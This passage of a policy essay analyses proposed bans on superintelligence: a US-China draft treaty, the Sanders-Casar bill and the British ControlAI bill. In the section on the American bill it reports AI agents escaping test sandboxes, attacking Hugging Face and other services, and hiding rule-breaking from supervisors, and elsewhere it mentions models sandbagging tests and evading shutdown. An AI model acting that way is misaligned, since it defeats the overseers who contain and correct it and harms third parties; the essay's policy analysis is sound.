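Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A deal between only the United States and China might last a couple of years. They base these figures on a 2025 comparison of models from different countries. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so the six-month figure doesn't estimate how long the world would be safe.

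The lead could last longer if Chinese companies struggled to advance without new American models to learn from, or shorter if they hired researchers whom American companies no longer needed. Still, the estimate explains why the draft requires other countries to stop too. Americans may want a slower pace anyway. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide for general readers that also argues against slowing alone, cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

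Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would:

- forgo beneficial AI;
- give up the American lead;
- risk leaking sensitive information;
- impose costs on industry and financial markets;
- create openings for authoritarian government.

On the last point, they reply that a race would concentrate power more, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

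China could reasonably doubt that the United States would give up its lead. Existing American models would keep running, while neither country could train new ones on a similar scale. The council would have to agree unanimously before any member received chip-making equipment, so the United States could permanently keep the best machines out of China. The restrictions on chip-making research might also cover China's efforts to catch up with Taiwan. A Chinese analyst could see the agreement as a ploy to preserve the American lead, and an American critic could call it naive for letting Chinese inspectors into American companies.

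Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. He argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. This threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also give Chinese leaders a reason to see the proposal as coercion.

### How the agreement would end

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and none of the fifteen articles sets a condition for lifting its restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions in their main text. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, should have a years-long record of success, and researchers should agree that its methods work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a single cautious development project under global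 monitoring. They expect this could take decades.

The council could amend the treaty only by consensus, so in practice the United States and China would have to agree to lift the ban, and either could keep it in place forever. The Statement on Superintelligence left open who would make this decision. It does require the public's consent, but the public would have no formal role under the treaty.

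A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable all its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The phrase about supreme interests comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. Smaller states might comply with these terms under pressure, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do so.

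Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two superpowers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or put key data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. A government that accepted a foreign switch would signal its commitment much more credibly than one that signed a withdrawal clause, but it would also have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

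### Measures against states that stay out

Members would first deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment. If a country still seemed to be pursuing superintelligence, members could use what Article XII calls Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, they would first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy facilities by military force. Any member could act without the council's prior approval, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

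Scher and colleagues add limits that Yudkowsky's airstrike clause lacked. Members could not use an operation to annex territory or overthrow a government. They would have to publish its purpose and the conditions for ending it, and the council would review it afterwards. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

The draft assumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A non-member that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would therefore risk attack for building a model that companies already sell access to. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits force before one happens.

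The threat might deter a weak country, but it is much less credible against a nuclear power. Abecassis points to former enemies who formed defensive coalitions against a common danger, but outsiders could fairly describe the coalition in this draft as two superpowers reserving a technology for themselves and bombing anyone who tried to catch up.

### Building the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical path to the agreement, because they do not expect governments to sign all of it at once. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the next, the two governments would open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate the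 limits and test verification before the full agreement took effect. The last two stages would be solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

By November 2026 diplomacy had reached parts of the first two stages. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about the technology's risks and benefits, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the emergency channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and that the two sides also planned to discuss safety warnings and methods for testing advanced AI. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how that promise would work.

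Neither government would have to stop training AI models to take these steps. The first real test would be exchanging data-centre locations, because this would give a rival a list of targets and a way to catch false declarations.

The draft needs the United States and China to supervise the AI supply chain together, but American chip policy was moving in a different direction. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that committed them to work together against theft and smuggling. China was not among them, and its foreign ministry criticised closed, exclusive groupings.

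## The American bill to ban superintelligence

Members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence after a summer in which AI companies repeatedly lost control of their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI later admitted that the agents had also accessed four other online services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained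 unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. They concluded that companies unable to contain today's systems should not build stronger ones. The incidents MeriTalk lists all began in tests, so better-isolated tests might have prevented them. But the companies had believed their tests were isolated, and a mistake of that kind would matter far more with a stronger system.

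### How the definition changed

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. In the release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, a system must exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general abilities.

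The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because AGI would match people without necessarily exceeding them. The next table applies both versions, and the definition in the preamble to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, to four imaginary systems.

| Imaginary system | 3 September summary | 23 September release | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals people in most domains but does not exceed them | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
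| Exceeds people in 60% of domains and is worse in the rest | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Far exceeds everyone at essentially all tasks | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Can make and release a virus that kills everyone, but does little else | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

The September bill is therefore stricter than the Statement, although it would let companies build AGI with federal approval. A foreign government that feared that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence would have found the first version more reassuring.

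Neither summary specifies which humans a system must exceed. If the comparison is with an average adult, a prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale qualify, since they do better than most people on many written tests. A comparison with the best specialist in each field would set a much higher bar. The ambiguity matters because the bill includes prison sentences, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that ordinary people cannot understand.

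The sponsors give overthrowing the federal government as an example of disempowering humanity. They do not mention overthrowing other governments, so a system that could overthrow only the Chinese government might escape both parts of the definition. The ban covers any "person or entity", but neither summary mentions the American armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a rival government would want to know whether the ban applies to them.

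### Warning signs below superintelligence

Because officials cannot safely wait until a finished system proves able to overpower them, the bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described this part of the bill as a ban on systems that display these traits. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, more mildly calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for.

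Any language model can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly every chatbot. If the bill treats that capacity only as a warning sign, officials could look for models that deceive their own supervisors, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. This second reading is easier to enforce and would achieve most of what the sponsors want.

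Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This feedback loop could turn AGI into superintelligence within a year or so. Banning it might do more to prevent superintelligence than the bill's definition of superintelligence, because inspectors could look for it in a company's working methods before a dangerous system existed.

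### The permanent ban and the temporary pause

The ban on superintelligence is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres that approvingly quoted the 2025 Statement, which calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support. The September bill drops those conditions, which avoids the problem of who would judge whether they had been met.

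The pause is a separate measure that would begin at once and cover weaker systems. It would apply to advanced AI, which the bill defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. An American company could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, something the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and idle time, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. A cluster of 1,000 would need almost four months, and the sixteen chips that their treaty would leave unmonitored would need 20 years. The threshold would therefore cover the large companies and hardly anyone else. It would also weaken with time. If training methods keep improving at their historical rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and escape the pause. This flaw would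 be minor in a pause of a few months but serious if the pause lasted several years.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody can say how long that would take. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire experts whom AI companies also want, and federal agencies often take a year or more to write a major rule.

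The condition also gives the president a great deal of influence. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling the department with industry allies and approving weak rules. A rival government would therefore learn more about the pause's likely length from the appointments than from the statute.

### The new department and the penalties

The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor advanced systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs".

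The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This duty makes sense for a system that has been built but not switched on, or for one that only just meets the definition. But a running system that could disempower humanity could presumably defeat the officials sent to destroy it, so the ban depends on the earlier checks.

Individuals who broke or tried to get around the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", a court case that would force them to dissolve, lose their charters and stop doing business permanently.

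These penalties would frighten executives, but they would not stop Congress from repealing the ban. They would not reassure a rival worried about repeal, because the government would face no penalty for breaking its word. They would be even less useful against a federal agency, which no court could dissolve. Binding the government itself would require something more, such as a treaty with foreign inspectors.

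### A ban that does not wait for other countries

The bill would be a unilateral renunciation, since both the ban and the pause would bind American companies whatever other countries did. The sponsors want diplomacy to follow, and the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and coordinate with allies. The new department would work on this with the State Department. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar argued for banning superintelligence and pursuing agreements as the United States did in the Cold War.

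The bill also calls for export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The British bill of the same month aims to prevent it abroad too, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, but the United States has far more control over the supply of AI chips.

Export controls would make an American renunciation harder to interpret. They are weak evidence of American aims by themselves, because even an aggressive United States would restrict chip sales, and Washington already restricts them to China. Under Kydd's theory, they also make the renunciation less reassuring, because a country that slows its rivals risks less by stopping. A Chinese planner could see the bill as a plan to stop the race while the United States is ahead and then keep everyone else from catching up.

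That reading does not explain why the bill also threatens Californian executives with prison. A government that only wanted to hold China back could use export controls alone and leave its own companies free to build superintelligence. Observers should therefore treat the domestic ban as evidence of moderate aims and the export controls as roughly neutral, if they can check whether the ban is working. The bill would create American inspectors, but neither of the sponsors' summaries describes a way for foreign governments to inspect American laboratories.

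The sponsors could reduce the suspicion by offering chips to countries that adopt a matching ban. The March data-centre bill came closer to this, as it would have barred exports of advanced chips to countries until they passed laws to protect people from AI. Scher and colleagues go further and presume approval for any member of their treaty that wants to buy chips. Neither summary of the September bill contains such an offer, so even a government that fully agreed with Sanders would not know whether a matching ban would get it any chips.

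### The objection that China would win

Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because they fear that American companies would stop while Chinese ones continued. This objection is easier to test against the bill than against a petition, because the bill specifies when the pause would end.

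Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead is about six months. If that is right, and the new department took six months to open and write its rules, American companies would resume with little or no lead. If it took a year, and the nearest Chinese company kept going at the same speed, that company could be about six months ahead. The estimate is rough, and export controls might slow Chinese companies, but the controls could not recover chips already smuggled into China.

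The permanent ban creates a different problem from the pause, because American companies could not legally build a superintelligence of their own even if a rival built one it could control. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view that nobody could control a superintelligence has little reason to worry about this.

At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Donald Trump argued against restraint on competitive grounds. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could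 pause for a few months and stay ahead. But if the winner takes everything, as he also says, even a small risk of losing would look intolerable.

Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams judged that he did not know the term had a specific meaning. A foreign official could read his speech as a promise to build machines far beyond human ability or as ordinary support for the AI industry. If Congress passed the bill, American law would ban superintelligence while American officials used almost the same word for existing AI such as chatbots.

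### What the sponsors answer

Casar replied that voluntary commitments, with each company following its own tolerance for risk, are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address China. If another country approves a dangerous drug, its own patients suffer first, whereas a dangerous superintelligence built abroad could harm everyone, including people in countries that had banned it.

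The sponsors' better answer is diplomatic. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping, China's leader, on limits that would include a ban on superintelligence. Xi was on a state visit to Washington the week the sponsors introduced the bill. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the same day for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He asked for much less than a ban, but neither country could trust the other to keep a ban without inspections.

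The bill would require American officials to negotiate, and its domestic ban might help or weaken those talks. They could show they were serious by pointing to companies that had already stopped. But they would have less to offer, since China would already have the American halt without conceding anything. They would need something else to trade, such as the export controls.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

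### Slowing down or stopping

Several company leaders also say that AI is moving too fast. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Sanders's office collected both remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The September bill leaves out their condition that others slow down too.

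Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Neither company promised never to build superintelligence.

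Sanders's office complained on 3 September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its earlier statements about halting. That was too harsh, since OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). But OpenAI decided itself when to pause and resume, which supports the senator's broader complaint that a handful of chief executives set their own rules.

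Ban advocates also think that slowing the race would only delay the same outcome. In a statement that Stan quotes, Sanders compared the companies to a driver heading for a cliff, who needs to brake and not merely slow down. If companies would reach superintelligence in two years at full speed, halving the pace would give safety researchers four years. If researchers need 30 years, as Yudkowsky thinks they may, companies would have to slow down fifteenfold, which would hardly differ from stopping. A company leader who expects a solution within four years would think that halving the pace is enough. The disagreement is mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

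Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2025 Statement, gave a further reason in a post quoted by CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He argued that companies cannot control even their present systems, and that if they did learn to control superintelligences, those systems would obey "a tiny handful of people". More time for safety research might solve the control problem, but it would not change who owned the superintelligences.

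Some of the companies' staff agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These two endorsements don't show how many of their colleagues share the fear.

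The bill is closer to the companies' proposals than the slogans suggest. Once the pause ended, companies could go on building more capable systems under federal supervision as long as they stayed below superintelligence, which is a compulsory version of pacing. The main differences are that Sanders and Casar would ban anyone from building superintelligence, enforce the ban with prison sentences, and begin in the United States without waiting for China.

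### The bill's prospects in Congress

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass. Members had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump had also preferred a voluntary system, and his June 2026 executive order invited developers to share advanced models with the government before releasing them.

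The sponsors said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back the House and the Senate in November 2026. A Democratic majority would allow hearings and perhaps a vote, but Trump could still veto the bill. Foreign governments could therefore take the bill's early progress as evidence of American opinion, but not yet of American policy.

Bloomington, Indiana, has its own ban on superintelligence, passed without waiting for Congress, which its author calls unenforceable. A city cannot control the sale of chips or stop a company from training a model in another state. The ban can record local opinion, which may encourage legislators with more power, but no foreign government would change its plans because of it.

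Pressure on Congress grew again on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* links the essay to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Nobody had verified the proof. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes the hypothesis as still unsolved and reports a more modest result, in which an unreleased Claude model improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

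Wang warned that people could lose control of AI that improved itself without limits. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI. He urged the industry, which could change course without a new law, to put safety first and to question whether superintelligence was inevitable. The essay is notable for treating the arrival of superintelligence as a choice, because Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejected a moratorium. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence is near, since Wang runs a laboratory trying to build it and his forecast makes that laboratory look important.

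The same day, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded that Congress should act instead by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, and that "it can't wait until 2027". Geoffrey Hinton had recently said Congress had "maybe a year" to act, but this bill had only six weeks left when Ansari responded. The Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

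Sanders, whose term runs until 2031, can reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where it will get a new number and start again in committee. He could restore the wider definition or add an offer to countries that pass a matching ban. Trump, who could veto it, stays in office until January 2029.

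## The British bill and the appeals of smaller powers

Five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill in Washington, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in London. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement".

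Unlike the United States or China, Britain could not slow the race much by stopping, because most of the leading companies are American and the nearest competitors are Chinese. A British ban would therefore matter mainly through its effect on other governments.

### A definition by effect

The fullest text is ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published before Sobel introduced the bill. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical words from the bill that reached Parliament. Sobel's earlier amendment was similar, covering AI that can "autonomously compromise national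 security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The American bill mainly compares a system with human thinkers, so it would cover some systems that the British definition would miss. An AI that surpassed people in medicine, law and mathematics but could not act on its own might count as superintelligence under the American bill but not the British one. Conversely, a program that could only break into computers, but did so well enough to disable the police and the army, would meet the British definition and might not meet the American one. The American bill also covers systems able to disempower humanity, but a system could defeat the authorities of one medium-sized country long before it could do that.

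A definition by effect describes what people fear, and it contains no number that better training methods could make obsolete. Its weakness is that whether a model qualifies depends on the defender. If Britain repaired its government networks, a model that had counted as a superintelligence might no longer be one. The same model could also qualify in a country with a small police force and not in the United States. Negotiators who put this definition into a treaty would have to decide which country's authorities to measure a model against. If they chose the weakest member's, the ban would cover models much less capable than what most people mean by superintelligence.

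Nobody could safely test a finished system against either definition, so officials would need something to measure beforehand. They could track cognitive performance by giving every new model the same examinations. Suppose a ban applied to any model that beat the best people in more than half of 200 listed fields, and a company's last three models did so in 40, 60 and 85. Officials would have good reason to stop the next training run. But they would still have to choose the fields, and a company could hold back a model's performance on the tests. Officials could test for effects by having models attack copies of government networks, but they could not replicate a whole government, including how ministers would respond to blackmail.

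The three main texts therefore all combine a definition with some earlier measure:

| Text | What makes a system superintelligence | What officials would watch for beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft | It can defeat the British authorities | Gains in four listed skills, and AI that does AI research |
| American bill, September release | It exceeds people across most domains, or could disempower humanity | Precursor characteristics, and training above 10^25 FLOP |
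| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | It can plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Training above the permitted FLOP limits |

### The control of precursors

In ControlAI's draft, the earlier measures are called precursors. Resources are the measurable inputs, and ministers would have to list compute as one. Large suppliers of compute, such as cloud companies, would have to keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one used and, if the supplier knew, what for. Any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. The draft sets no FLOP threshold, so the government could track where compute went but could not treat a training run as an offence for its size alone.

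Skills are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring enough money to obtain infrastructure or staff;
- developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed drones.

Each counts only if the AI could do it with no meaningful human direction. A chatbot that helps a criminal write a fraudulent email would not qualify, but an agent that chose the victims and collected the money might. The clause on manipulation excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. Without that exception, a persuasive political chatbot could count as a step towards superintelligence.

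The remaining category is accelerants, or research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research, in which AI systems choose or shape the work without a person approving each major stage in advance. Pursuing it deliberately would be a crime. Casar said his bill targeted the same practice.

The criminal law would apply well before anyone had built a superintelligence. It would be an offence to try to develop one, to help develop one, or to take a reckless risk of doing either. Deliberately producing a significant improvement in one of the four skills would count as helping. If a company's work led to such an improvement by accident, the court would presume a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead. Developers could not use the benefits of their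 work or a voluntary safety code as a defence. The court could credit only precautions against creating a superintelligence, not precautions for managing one.

These rules reach much further than the definition suggests. General-purpose models tend to get better at programming with each release, which usually makes them better at breaking into software too. ControlAI anticipated this, so developers would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding the listed skills and manage related abilities that might transfer. If regulators applied those duties strictly, a British laboratory could keep building specialised systems for medicine or weather forecasting but would struggle to release a stronger general-purpose model. I think the precursor rules would restrict British companies more than the ban itself.

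Individuals would face up to life in prison, compared with 20 years under the American bill. Companies would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so its fine could reach about $35 billion, with up to $48 million more for each day the offence continued. If a court could convict only the London subsidiary and not the parent company, the fine would be a tiny fraction of that.

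Foreign governments would look closely at how the bill applies to the state. The American sponsors' summaries mention neither the armed forces nor the intelligence agencies. Under ControlAI's draft, the ban and the precursor rules bind the Crown, which in British law means the government and the armed forces. The draft would probably make it illegal for the military to build AI that attacks enemy networks on its own, and few defence ministries would accept that willingly.

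But the part of the draft on inspections and penalties contains no such clause, and British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless Parliament makes that clear. The home secretary would also authorise inspections, so one minister would be checking on another. A rival could reasonably believe that Britain's companies had stopped but still wonder whether its intelligence services had.

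### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

The draft would require the home secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence, with inspections that give reasonable assurance of compliance. Ministers would have to convene or co-host at least two ministerial meetings a year and report annually to Parliament, stating their negotiating aims in the first report. A court could perhaps make ministers hold the meetings, but it could not make them secure an agreement. The British ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did, and the draft sets no condition for lifting it.

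The 2026 draft would last until Parliament repealed it. By contrast, *A Narrow Path* (2024), an earlier plan by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors, proposed that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years, to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems. Countries would begin with their own laws, and international institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing them. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, *A Narrow Path* argues for a treaty on the grounds that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so a national ban helps only if it leads to a worldwide one.

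The plan would be hard to carry out if a powerful state refused to join. ControlAI's draft would let members of an agreement adopt measures that "induce the accession of non-parties". These could include giving countries that join access to chips or trade, and withdrawing it from countries that stay out. Unlike Yudkowsky's article and the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the draft does not mention bombing or sabotage.

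The bill does require secret plans in case someone abroad develops a superintelligence or seems likely to. The plans would coordinate the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and protect essential services. Ministers would have to test them every six months and publish only a summary. Most of this reads as civil defence, but because the plans would involve the armed forces and cover foreign laboratories, a Chinese or Russian officer could not rule out something more aggressive.

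The draft also requires ministers to work with the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Ministers could choose whether to hold talks with other countries, including China. ControlAI may have named the Five Eyes because Britain already shares intelligence with them, but if the aim was for Beijing to see the proposal as neutral, it would have been better to name China as well.

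### The case for British leadership

The House of Lords had discussed superintelligence several times before the bill appeared. On 8 January 2026 a peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Later that month Lord Hunt opened a debate on the subject and made the most developed argument for Britain acting first.

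Hunt cited embryo research as a precedent. In 1984, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which Parliament later made law. In his speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Hunt argued that the framework settled public concerns and became "a national competitive advantage" in fertility research and care. He expected the same advantage from early rules on AI. He also urged ministers to take Demis Hassabis at his word that he would support a pause if others joined.

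The comparison supports Hunt's argument that a rule one country thinks through carefully can spread, since several other countries adopted a 14-day limit without any treaty. It supports the economic part of his argument less well. Warnock's limit permitted research up to the fourteenth day, and British clinics and laboratories gained their advantage from that permitted research. A ban on superintelligence would leave comparable room only if companies could build profitable AI below the limit, and the precursor rules would reduce that room. The risks also differ, because a foreign laboratory that grew an embryo for 20 days would have put nobody in Britain in danger, while a superintelligence built abroad could.

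Three days before Hunt's debate, Westminster Brief recorded a similar question in the Lords about what national regulation could achieve when researchers can develop AI almost anywhere. Britain alone could achieve fairly little. ControlAI's draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so work done wholly abroad would not be an offence. Google could move its most advanced research from London to California and continue it under American law.

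Hunt and ControlAI could reply that the law is meant to start negotiations, and that a British minister would argue more convincingly for a ban after accepting one at home. Sobel had argued for a ban in Britain in December 2025, before ControlAI had a bill for him to introduce. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), he called for the government's promised AI law to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, and complained that ministers had still not introduced that law more than a year after the election.

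### The letter to Burnham and the government's refusal

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell signed, as did the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. ControlAI published the letter. Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support the group's wider call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

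The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so it would bring together nearly every government able to build superintelligence or supply the equipment for it. But it cannot make law, and it issues joint declarations only when all its members agree. The signatories partly allowed for this by calling for "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat". Such a coalition could begin without the United States or China, but it could not prevent superintelligence unless both joined.

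On the day Sobel presented the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government had refused to back a ban and that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks instead. The government later repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

Ministers' earlier answers in Parliament help to explain the refusal. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd said that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, that the government had to take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026 Lord Leong pointed to Britain's work through the G7, the G20, the United Nations and other bodies (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026).

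Baroness Lloyd's argument from uncertainty is weak against the ban itself, which would do little harm if nobody can build superintelligence. It is stronger against the precursor rules, which would restrict companies immediately because of a danger that might never arise. The argument from existing rules has weakened since 2025 because those rules did not stop AI agents from breaking into other organisations' systems during the summer's tests.

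By October the government was claiming leadership on AI safety, but it could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

### The second reading and the Manchester Compact

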